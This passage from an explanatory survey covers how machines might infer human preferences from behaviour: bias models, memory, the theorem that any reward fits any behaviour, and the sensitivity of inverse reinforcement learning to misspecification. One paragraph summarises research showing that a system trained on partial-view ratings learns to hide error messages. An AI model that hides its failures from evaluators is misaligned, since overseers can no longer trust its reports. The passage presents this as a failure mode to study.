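In one test, the data showed the same person eating at the donut shop twice and at the café once. The model assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that they preferred donuts, and could explain the café visit only as noise.

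Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with the judgements of people who saw the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the person knew about all the restaurants and had previously gone to the café. They rated temptation the most plausible explanation for both routes. In the second, 71 people had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the three most common types of explanation were the three that the model ranked highest. In the third, 50 people saw the three meals, and 54% thought the person preferred the café.

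The first two experiments support the claim that people explain odd behaviour by ignorance and temptation rather than by random error. The third is weaker evidence because its margin of error was seven percentage points, which makes the result compatible with an even split. Agreement with human judges also doesn't establish what the person wanted, and Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such methods.

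The model also makes a normative assumption by treating the undiscounted values as the person's preferences and the pull of the nearby donut as a bias. Evans and colleagues have in mind cases such as a smoker who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. Most people would probably agree with them about the smoker. People might disagree about someone who plans to eat at the vegetarian café every week but enjoys a donut every time, and the record of meals would not settle the disagreement.

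### How a bias can reveal more

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that a biased person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided that the observer knows exactly what the bias is.

Several biases can be modelled as changes to the way a rational person calculates the value of a state. Replacing the maximum over actions with a softer rule gives Boltzmann rationality. Changing the transition function can produce an optimist, who overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or someone with an illusion of control, who treats likely outcomes as nearly certain. A smaller discount factor γ gives a short-sighted person. Other changes produce loss aversion, hyperbolic discounting, and a tendency to judge an experience by its best moment.

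A bias can help the inference because behaviour reveals a preference only if a different preference would have led to different behaviour. One of Chan and colleagues' grids has a large reward worth 4 and a smaller one that may be worth 1 or nothing. A rational person goes to the large reward in either case, so an observer learns nothing about the smaller one. A short-sighted person goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing, so one trip shows the observer which it is. Random errors can also help, because they show how close two options are in value.

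Chan and colleagues simulated people in 20 small, randomly generated environments and gave the observer 64 possible reward functions to choose between. They scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it finally assigned to the true reward, so lower is better. For every bias except loss aversion, there was some strength at which the observer did better than with a rational person, once the observer had seen enough behaviour. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the inference harder, so these results don't show that biases usually help.

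Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where an observer had to infer which of four reward functions a driver had. Before the observer saw any driving, the log loss was 1.39. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four reward functions, and the loss stayed at 1.38. With a driver who planned only three steps ahead, it fell to 0.69, which is equivalent to narrowing four possibilities down to two. The short-sighted driver revealed a strong preference for speed by leaving the road to overtake. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though behaviour like leaving the road would be safer to demonstrate in a simulator.

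The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed Boltzmann rationality but the person had some other bias, the inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In the example of Alice's procrastination, an observer who began with even odds had a log loss of 0.69. After watching her for six days and assuming Boltzmann rationality, the observer gave the truth a probability of 2%, which raised the loss to 3.9. Similarly, the short-sighted person in the grid goes to the small reward because they haven't looked far enough ahead to consider the large one, and the observer wrongly concludes that the person values the two rewards nearly equally.

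Inference with an approximate model of a person's bias was often more accurate than inference that assumed Boltzmann rationality. In many cases this held even when the observer assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or confused two forms of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting heavily. Getting the extra information that a bias can provide takes a much more precise model.

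All of these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that to check an inference about a real person, researchers would need to know that person's true reward function, which they could learn only by making assumptions about the same biases they were trying to study. In these experiments the observer was also told which bias to consider. Inferring both the bias and the reward from behaviour is harder.

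### Forgetting

Memory is another source of false beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them. An observer whose model doesn't include forgetting may conclude that the person wants to reset passwords. Ordinary models of uncertainty don't solve this, because they assume that people remember everything they have seen.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who plans as well as possible with an unreliable memory. The simulated person starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze, and an object in a room at the bottom shows which of the two arms at the top holds the reward. At each step, the person forgets each sighting of the object with probability θ, then forms beliefs from whatever they still remember.

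Under this rule, a person with θ = 0 looks once and goes to the correct arm. With θ = 0.4, they stay to look several times, because a single sighting is still remembered after three steps only 22% of the time, while at least one of three equally old sightings is remembered 52% of the time. With θ = 0.7, they set off, forget and go back to check. With θ = 1, they guess without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory might think that the people with θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.7 enjoyed looking at the object.

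Zhu and colleagues' method tracks many possible values of θ and, for each one, many possible versions of what the person remembers. Each new action raises the weight of the versions under which it was likely. After 100 steps, the average error in the estimate of θ was 0.009, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps. They also trained an assistant that used these estimates. It mostly did not intervene when people had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and more often told the most forgetful people directly where to go.

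These results are strong, but the conditions were favourable. The observer knew the reward, the maze and the form that forgetting took, and the true value of θ was always one of the 11 values the observer considered. The method infers memory and beliefs, so like the tennis study, it is a way to learn what people think when their goal is known. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their account of memory is probably too simple for realistic behaviour.

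Limited attention can be even harder to recognise, because it may look exactly like random error. Rawat and Rust describe a model by Matejka and McKay in which people decide how much to find out about their options before choosing. Learning more takes effort, so they stop before they are certain, and their choices follow the same softmax formula as Boltzmann rationality. The model covers only one-off choices. Extending it to a sequence of choices would require tracking what the person has learned so far.

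### Asking people to compare

An observer can also show people two records of behaviour and ask which is better. The observer then doesn't have to work out what people were planning, but still needs a model of how they judge. The usual model applies the Boltzmann rule to the total reward in each record, so people prefer record A to record B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β[G(A) − G(B)])), where G is the sum of the rewards.

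Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often judge records of behaviour by regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour, rather than by total reward. Suppose each step gives a walker a reward of −1. One record shows three steps towards home and the other shows three steps away from it. Neither walker gets home, so both totals are −3, and the usual model, which compares totals, predicts an even split. The second record has a regret of 6, because the walker wasted three steps and needs three more to undo them. With β = 1, someone who judges by regret prefers the first record 99.8% of the time. An observer who assumes this person is comparing totals will infer that each step towards home is worth 2 more than each step away. If the walker then moved to a house in the opposite direction,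 the inferred reward would favour steps away from the new home. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's judgements better than total reward did in a simple driving game.

Evaluators may also see only part of what happened and fill in the rest from their beliefs, a case that Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Suppose a successful software installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0, and evaluators who see no error messages are 90% sure that the installation worked. They will rate a failure with hidden error messages at 9. An observer who assumes they saw everything will infer that people like failed installations as long as the errors are hidden, and a system trained on these ratings will learn to hide errors. Lang and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which a system wastes effort on making its good work visible. They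 show that modelling what the evaluators saw and believed sometimes makes it possible to recover the correct values, but that in other cases several answers fit the ratings equally well.

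## Can preferences and irrationality be learned together from behaviour?

Most observers in the previous section had some help, such as knowing the person's goal or type of bias. An observer of a real person often knows neither the goals nor the errors, and has to infer both from the same behaviour.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that learning preferences and irrationality together would be difficult even with perfect data. Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thinks that finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants is a wide open problem even for this observer. The observer can already predict the person perfectly from the table, but has no way to tell which parts of the behaviour are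 mistakes. A simple model of errors may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubts that it would be for designing a city or running a company.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p that maps reward functions to policies. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and confusion. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. For simplicity, they assume that the person always does the same thing in the same state, that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly.

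The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, take the planner that outputs π whatever the reward is. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function. It also rules out very few planners, only those that don't produce π for any reward.

In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour under a given reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summing over all planners p.

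The observer can't calculate this without P(p), a prior probability for each way of being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this need for a prior to David Hume's argument that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is.

The ambiguity matters a great deal to a machine that acts for the person. Let the regret of a policy be the value of the best policy under the person's reward function minus the value of the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which states that for any policy π the machine might follow,

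max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R),

where the maximum on the left is over all reward functions and the one on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′. To see why, take the reward function R′ for which some policy has the largest possible regret, M. The better π does on R′, the worse it does on −R′. Its regrets on the two add up to at least M, so one of them is at least M/2.

Suppose a person abstains from smoking every morning and smokes every evening, and each wrong choice can reduce their reward by at most 2, or 4 a day. If a machine made these choices for them and had no information about their planner, it could limit its worst-case expected regret to 2 a day by tossing a coin each time. No policy guarantees less, even with a perfect record of the person's behaviour.

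### Five explanations of a smoker

The table lists five pairs of planner and reward function that produce exactly this behaviour. The last column shows what a machine would do if it adopted each explanation and maximised its reward function.

| Explanation | Morning reward (abstain, smoke) | Evening reward (abstain, smoke) | Planner | What the machine would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to quit, gives in at night | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Best action in the morning, worst in the evening | Prevent all smoking |
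| Indifferent planner | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Abstain in the morning and smoke in the evening, whatever the reward | Anything |
| Greedy planner | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest immediate reward | Leave things as they are |
| Anti-rational planner | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest immediate reward | Reverse both habits |
| Wants to smoke, fails in the morning | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Worst action in the morning, best in the evening | Make them smoke all day |

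Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three explanations degenerate. Anyone can construct them from any policy without knowing anything about the person. The indifferent planner is paired with a reward of zero for everything, and the greedy planner with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person did. The anti-rational planner chooses the action with the least reward and is paired with the negative of the greedy planner's reward, so the two reversals cancel out. Under these explanations, either none or all of the person's choices are mistakes.

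The last row reverses the first in the same way. It sounds odd, but it might fit someone whose family disapproves of smoking at breakfast. The greedy explanation would also be correct for someone who enjoys only an evening cigarette. So a degenerate explanation may be true of one person's smoking. It becomes absurd when it covers a whole life, because it implies that whenever the person forgot an appointment or misread a map, they wanted to.

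Observing the person in another environment doesn't separate their preferences from their irrationality. Swapping the destinations of L and R earlier revealed whether the person liked the action or the place, but only because the observer knew how the person planned. Suppose the smoker goes on holiday and abstains all day. The indifferent planner then includes abstaining on holiday, and the greedy planner's reward function assigns it a reward of 1. Both explanations are built from the whole policy, so they fit it in every environment. An observer who has seen only some of the behaviour can build the same kinds of explanation from that behaviour and their best prediction of the rest.

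### Why simplicity doesn't exclude them

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Under the usual prior based on this measure, an explanation's probability halves with each extra bit in its shortest program.

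Their argument starts from any pair (p, R) that is compatible with the policy. A program that outputs the pair can also output the policy if it has one more short instruction, to apply p to R. So K(π) is at most slightly more than K(p, R). Given the policy, another short instruction builds any of the degenerate pairs, for example "ignore the reward and follow π". It follows that

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

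for every compatible pair, where c is the length of these extra instructions. This includes the simplest pair, so the degenerate pairs are always within c bits of the minimum. The same reasoning covers the reversed pair (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. It takes only two minus signs to get from "wants to quit" to "wants to smoke".

The size of c depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct explanation of a person and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring c to be small, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The requirement seems fair, since a language that already contained the answer would supply the missing assumption.

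Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't count a program's running time. The greedy planner is slow because it has to run the policy once for every available action to find the one with a reward of 1. With 100 actions, that takes about 100 times as long as running the policy once. But this slowdown would add less than 7 bits to a common measure that sums the program's length and the logarithm of its running time, and the indifferent planner isn't slow.

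Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't work either, because the greedy planner and the zero reward are both very simple. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could then use the indifferent explanation for some states and the greedy one for the rest.

### Is the reasonable explanation really more complex?

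So far the argument shows that the degenerate explanations are close to the simplest, but not that they are simpler than the reasonable explanation, the one that fits people's judgements about what is rational. If the reasonable explanation were the simplest and the degenerate ones were 20 bits longer, the prior would favour the reasonable one by about a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a second claim, that the reasonable explanation is much more complex than the simplest one. They present this as a conjecture and give three reasons for it.

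One is the amount of detail a reasonable explanation has to contain. People will pay more for an item after seeing an irrelevant high number, an effect known as anchoring. A full explanation has to specify how strong anchoring is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Another reason is that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, people disagree about which answers to well-known decision problems are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation of a person's behaviour would therefore also contain information about whoever produced it. Lastly, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

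Critics have replied in online discussions that these reasons show only that the reasonable explanation is complex, and that behaviour is complex too. The shortest program that generates a person's policy might represent what the person wants and how they plan, much as the person's brain presumably does. In that case the degenerate explanations would contain the reasonable one plus a few extra instructions, so Occam's razor would favour the reasonable one.

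The critics add that the same argument would undermine physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. They could instead assume that the universe began empty and that a law lists everything that has happened. Few people think this possibility makes Occam's razor useless in physics.

Armstrong answers that physicists mainly want to predict events, and that Occam's razor also works for predicting a person. He says that separating the person's preferences from their mistakes is a further step that physicists don't have to take. The critics reply that physicists do need to separate laws from initial conditions, for instance to work out what would have happened under different conditions.

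Armstrong also argues that a reasonable explanation contains more information than the policy, because it implies how large a mistake the person is making in every state. The degenerate explanations give the same trivial answer everywhere. A program for the reasonable explanation must therefore be long enough to generate both the policy and this complicated pattern of mistakes. The critics object that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove, because the pattern might follow from the policy in some simple way. Armstrong accepts that it might, but nobody has found such a way, and he counts that as evidence against it.

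The conjecture remains unproved, and neither side has shown what the shortest program for a human policy looks like. Even in the critics' best case, where the shortest program has identifiable parts, it might have many of them, and somebody would have to decide which were preferences and which were errors. The reversed explanation differs from the reasonable one by only a few bits, so simplicity can provide only weak evidence about whether the smoker wants to quit.

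Other critics accept the theorem but expect a few modest assumptions to be enough to separate preferences from irrationality. One proposal scores each explanation on how well the planner and reward together predict behaviour, how well the reward alone predicts it, and how simple the planner and reward each are. In the smoker example, the greedy explanation's reward predicts both habits, while the "wants to quit" reward predicts only the morning one. But the "wants to quit" reward is simpler because it stays the same all day. Whether the evening cigarette counts as a mistake depends on how heavily the score weights simplicity against prediction, and behaviour can't determine that weight.

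Armstrong notes that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the degenerate explanations. The simplest remaining explanations would be almost as bad, and excluding those would take more information. Armstrong expects that the observer would end up specifying the reasonable explanation by hand.

### Learning the biases from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well an observer could learn a person's reward function and biases together with a few such assumptions. They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because an anti-rational planner with the opposite reward would produce the same behaviour and could also plan in the same way across those environments. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the person's reward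 function in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

They represent the planner as a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates the repeated calculation of Q-values. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. In the version with known rewards, the observer trains the network on 7,000 policies and the reward functions behind them. The observer then keeps the network fixed and infers the reward function behind each of 1,000 other policies, adjusting it until the network's output matches what the person did.

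In the version without known rewards, the observer first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour and uses it to make an initial guess at the rewards behind 8,000 real policies. The observer then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Starting from an optimal planner builds in the assumption that people are nearly optimal.

The simulated people moved around 14 × 14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six types: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, naive hyperbolic discounters and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each type was tested with and without Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner obtained when it used the inferred reward function. The first four results columns use the same kind of network, and the last uses exact calculations that assume nearly optimal behaviour.

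| Person | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn from known rewards | Learn both together | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Naive, no noise | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Overconfident, no noise | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |

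Learning the biases beat both standard assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss in performance from using a neural network outweighed this benefit. For an optimal person, the exact planner achieved 98.1%, and the learned planners 86.9% and 86.2%. The full results are less one-sided, because the exact planner did better than learning from known rewards on all six types without noise, even the biased ones, but failed badly on several of the noisy ones. An exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise might have done well on both.

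When the observer learned the planner and the rewards together without starting from an optimal planner, the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet, as in the example of the 99 dull days, the version with the wrong rewards made the best predictions. When the walls moved, it correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's actions, while the exact planner, whose inferred rewards were nearly perfect, predicted only 25.7%. These accuracies are low partly because several actions are often equally good.

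Both sets of assumptions are hard to satisfy outside a simulation. Shah and colleagues point out that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, because they use rules of thumb specific to each. Shah told the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2020) that the version with known rewards was unrealistic, though useful for building intuition. A researcher can tell volunteers to land a spacecraft, but can't be sure they care only about landing it.

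### Going straight from behaviour to reward

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) keep the known rewards but train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, instead of learning a planner. They train it on many examples of behaviour, each paired with the reward behind it. On the mazes of Shah and colleagues, the network came close to the maximum score for every type of person.

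They also prove that with enough data, the method's predictions approach the average reward function among people who behave in the observed way, and that maximising this average is the best available choice. Suppose 70% of the people in the data who smoke only in the evening want to quit, and 30% enjoy the cigarette. The average evening reward is 0.7 for abstaining and 0.3 for smoking, so a machine maximising the average would stop all of them from smoking, including the 30% who enjoy it. The method shows which mistake would affect fewer people, but it can't determine whether any one of them wants to quit.

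In further tests, a simulated robot arm had to pick up and move an object. The demonstrations were gestures in which the arm reached towards the target without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress.

The method also worked when the demonstrations systematically aimed at the wrong place, as long as the error was consistent enough to reverse. It needed the known rewards to learn this error, because from behaviour alone, an arm that aims at the wrong place looks just like one with a different goal.

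The method also needs many labels. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. In the pick-and-place task, with demonstrations that circled a wrong position, the score fell from 78% to 2% when there were only 80 tasks and 100 labels per task. When the labels didn't cover every state that a policy might reach, the network sometimes inferred rewards that a policy could exploit. The guarantee holds only if new people behave like those in the training data. Schwarzer and colleagues took their labels from a simulator and left open how to get them from people.

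Other recent work tries to learn about errors without such a large collection of known rewards. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that people pay uneven attention to different features when they demonstrate a task. Its method gives each feature its own rationality parameter, so the robot need not infer from a careless demonstration that the person doesn't mind spilling coffee. The robot then directs the person's attention to features it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. It can attribute differences between the two sets of demonstrations to attention only because the method assumes that the reward stays the same while the rationality parameters differ. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) also treats limited attention as a source of error that an observer can estimate. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*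 (2026), earlier methods for learning people's errors assume that their policies stay fixed over time.

### Where could the missing assumptions come from?

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. Armstrong thinks these judgements feel simple because people make them instinctively, although writing them down as a program would be very hard.

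An observer could try to learn from the judgements themselves. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, the post in which Armstrong first presented the theorem, asks why people are so sure that anchoring is a bias rather than an odd preference for paying more after seeing a high number. If nearly everyone agrees that the number is irrelevant, the observer could assume that it doesn't affect what the chocolate is worth to the buyer. This would work best where agreement is strong, so it would do little to settle whether the smoker's evening cigarette is a mistake. Another limit is that people often don't notice their own biases.

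Some critics of the theorem argue that what people say about themselves would exclude the degenerate explanations. Armstrong replies that speaking is also behaviour, so the observer still needs to know when to believe what people say. Suppose that 90% of smokers who want to quit say so, and that 30% of those who don't want to quit also say so, out of politeness. Smokers who want to quit are then three times as likely to say "I want to quit" as those who don't, so the statement is evidence of a real wish to quit. If every smoker said it to please their doctor, it would be no evidence. These percentages are facts about the planner, so the observer can't infer them from behaviour without further assumptions.

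Armstrong later proposed building up a person's values from many small preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* describes these as simple comparisons that rank A above B within the mental model the person was using at the time. The method sorts the comparisons into levels, with preferences about other preferences higher up, and combines them from the top down. A smoker's wish not to want cigarettes could then help determine how much weight the craving gets. This ordering is a normative assumption, and someone who thinks cravings are as much a part of a person as their resolutions could reject it.

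The observer might also look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold would beat her, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his manner that he has the winning cards, and want to flatter him by losing.

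Her action is the same either way, but the calculations behind it differ. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. An observer who could read these calculations would know which outcome Alice wanted, provided they could tell which part represented her chance of winning. In a program, a variable's name may identify that part, but the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

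*Learning human preferences* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does, white-box knowledge covers its internal mechanism, and structured white-box knowledge also covers what the parts of that mechanism are for. In an exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes suggested that a perfect model of the brain might not help without a function that converts the brain's state into beliefs, preferences and biases.

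Even complete knowledge of an agent's mechanism can leave its preferences undetermined. The post that introduced the theorem describes a machine whose entire program is to keep pressing one button until somebody presses a switch, and then keep pressing another. If the machine were a person, the switch might be brain surgery that forced them to act against their wishes. It could equally be something that freed them from a tiresome obligation or changed what they enjoyed. The program is the same in all three cases, so an observer needs something beyond it to decide whether the person wanted to press the first button, the second, or each in turn.

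## How wrong can the model be before the inferred preferences mislead?

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers can tell real people's data apart from data generated by the standard models. Gradually improving the models would be enough if a nearly correct model always led to nearly correct preferences, but it may not be enough if a tiny error can reverse the inferred preferences.

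### Two standards of success

Skalse and Abate analyse this with two functions. The observer assumes the behavioural model f, but the person follows a different rule, g. A person with the true reward function R* follows the policy g(R*). An observer with unlimited data looks for a reward function R_H that would produce the same policy under the assumed model, so that f(R_H) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if every reward function the observer could find in this way is equivalent to the true one:

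if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ ≡ R₂.

The definition also requires that the person never does anything f rules out, and that the observer would get an equivalent reward function if f were correct.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether reward functions are equivalent, both defined for a particular transition function and discount factor. The weaker standard requires the reward functions to have the same best policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a machine can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others.

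Three changes to a reward function preserve the full ranking of policies: potential shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. As an example of redistribution, suppose a trip to the café is worth 5 if it is open, which happens 80% of the time, and 0 if it is closed. Someone who values the trip at 4 in either case has the same average and behaves in the same way. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

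An observer with a wrong model can still rank policies correctly if the person behaves as the model would predict for another reward function that ranks them the same way. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 acts like one with β = 1 and rewards twice as large. An observer who assumes that β = 1 will infer the doubled rewards, which rank every policy correctly.

### Which errors are harmless?

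The table shows what Skalse and Abate prove for the three standard models.

| The observer assumes | The best policies are right if | The full ranking is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | The person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | The person acts as the model predicts for some reward function with the same best policies | Only β is wrong |
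| Optimality | The model is exactly right | No guarantee, even if the model is right |

(The last entry has an exception for environments with one state and two actions.)

In symbols, the condition for a Boltzmann observer to find the best policies is that in every state s,

π(a | s) > 0 for every action a, and argmax π(a | s) = argmax Q(s, a),

where argmax picks out the action or actions with the highest value. The pattern of the person's other choices doesn't matter. Suppose that going to the café is worth 3.6 to them, going to the park 2.7 and staying at home 0. They go to the café on 60% of Saturdays and split the rest evenly between the park and home. An observer who assumes that β = 1 will conclude that the café is worth log 3 ≈ 1.1 more than either alternative, and that the alternatives are equally good. An assistant relying on this would correctly choose the café. But if the café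 were out of reach one week, the assistant would see no reason to prefer the park to staying at home.

Systematic biases can break this condition, because it has to hold in every state. If Alice, the procrastinator, cares about finishing her paper, she violates the condition on each of the eight days she puts it off.

For a Boltzmann observer to get the full ranking right, the person's policy must have the form

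π(a | s) ∝ exp(β(R) Q(s, a)),

where β may depend on the person's reward function R but not on the state. People who take more care over some decisions than others don't fit this. Suppose a better lunch is worth 0.9 to someone who chooses lunch with β = 1, and a better train seat is worth 0.5 to them, but they choose seats with β = 3. An observer who assumes that β = 1 throughout will infer values of 0.9 and 1.5. These give the right choice in each case, but an assistant that could help with only one of the two would help with the train seat, when lunch matters more.

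Mistaking one standard model for another can be worse. If the park had a third path, also worth 3, someone who followed the causal entropy model would go to the park on 52% of Saturdays, because under that model people favour places with many decent options. The café would still have the higher Q-value, but an observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the park was better.

An observer who assumes optimality has no margin for error, because they will count any action the person takes among the best.

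Skalse and Abate expect an error like a wrong β to be harmless in many other models too. In any model where small changes in the rewards produce only small changes in behaviour, the size of the rewards must affect behaviour. If it didn't, shrinking a person's rewards towards zero would leave their behaviour unchanged, so they would behave like someone with no preferences. But the size of the rewards doesn't affect the ranking, so an observer can misjudge it without harm.

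### Wrong dynamics and wrong discount factors

If the observer assumes a transition function T₁ but a different one, T₂, governs the person's choices, then under any of the three standard models the observer may infer a reward function with the wrong best policies. This can happen whether they then use the reward function under T₁, T₂ or some third transition function. The same is true of a wrong discount factor, provided that the person's actions make some difference to what happens next. Skalse and Abate's proofs use only the fact that redistribution or shaping leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so they also cover many other models.

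These results alone don't show that the errors are large. When Skalse and Abate first proved them in 2023, they presumed that a nearly correct transition function or discount factor would lead to a similar ranking of policies. Checking this required a measure of how different two reward functions are.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain why the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards is a poor measure of how much the preferences differ. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 makes the distance large but doesn't change how the options are ranked. If one person values the café at 0.01 more than the park and another values it at 0.01 less, the distance is tiny but their rankings are opposite.

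The alternative is a family of measures called STARC (standardised reward comparison). The version used in the proofs first replaces each reward function with the smallest one that shaping and redistribution can produce from it. It then rescales the result to length 1, unless every reward is zero, and takes half the ordinary distance between the two standardised functions:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

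The distance ranges from 0, when the rankings are identical, to 1, when they are opposite. For a single repeated choice, the first step amounts to subtracting the average value of the options. In the example with the café, the park and home, the true values are 3.6, 2.7 and 0, and the observer infers 1.1, 0 and 0, so the distance is 0.39.

If this distance is small, the regret from choosing policies by one reward function instead of the other is at most a small fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. If it is large, the regret can be a large fraction of that gap. Skalse and Abate prove that any other measure with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

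The earlier presumption was too optimistic by this measure. However small the error in the transition function or the discount factor, there is no guaranteed limit below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true reward functions. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised functions.

### How a slight change can reverse the ranking

The cause is an ambiguity that remains even when every assumption is correct. A correct Boltzmann or causal entropy model gives the right ranking in the environment where the person acted. But under any other transition function, two reward functions that both fit the person's behaviour in the original environment can be a distance of 1 apart. This holds whatever the person's true reward function is, even if the dynamics change in only one state.

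Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid with a slippery floor. Someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right, and the other directions work the same way. The table gives two reward functions that fit their description.

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Moving diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
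| Moving straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Moving straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Moving diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Average for trying to go right, slippery floor | 1 | 1 |
| Average for trying to go right, dry floor | 1 | −1 |

On the slippery floor, both reward functions favour going right by the same amount, so no amount of observation there would distinguish them. On a dry floor, where people always move in the direction they choose, one favours going right and the other favours going left.

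The floor changes a lot in this example, but a much smaller change can have the same effect if the false reward function is extreme enough. Suppose a coffee is worth 5 to the person and finding the café closed is worth 0. If the café is open 80% of the time, the average is 4. A false reward function in which a coffee is worth 25 and a closed café −80 gives the same average. If the café is open only 79% of the time, the true average falls to 3.95, which still beats a park path at 3, but the average under the false reward function falls to 2.95, so the park looks better. If the chance of finding the café open fell by only a tenth as much, a false reward function could still reverse the choice, but a coffee would have to be worth more than 200 and a closed café about −800.

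With reward shaping, a small change in the discount factor can also reverse which option looks better. Suppose going straight to work is worth 1 more to a person than stopping at a shop on the way. A false reward function adds 180 for entering the shop and subtracts 200 for leaving it one step later. With γ = 0.9, these cancel, because 180 − 0.9 × 200 = 0. With γ = 0.89, they add 2 to the value of stopping, so stopping looks better by 1.

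An observer with the wrong transition function faces the same ambiguity, because they are in effect using a reward function from one environment in another.

### How much depends on the worst case?

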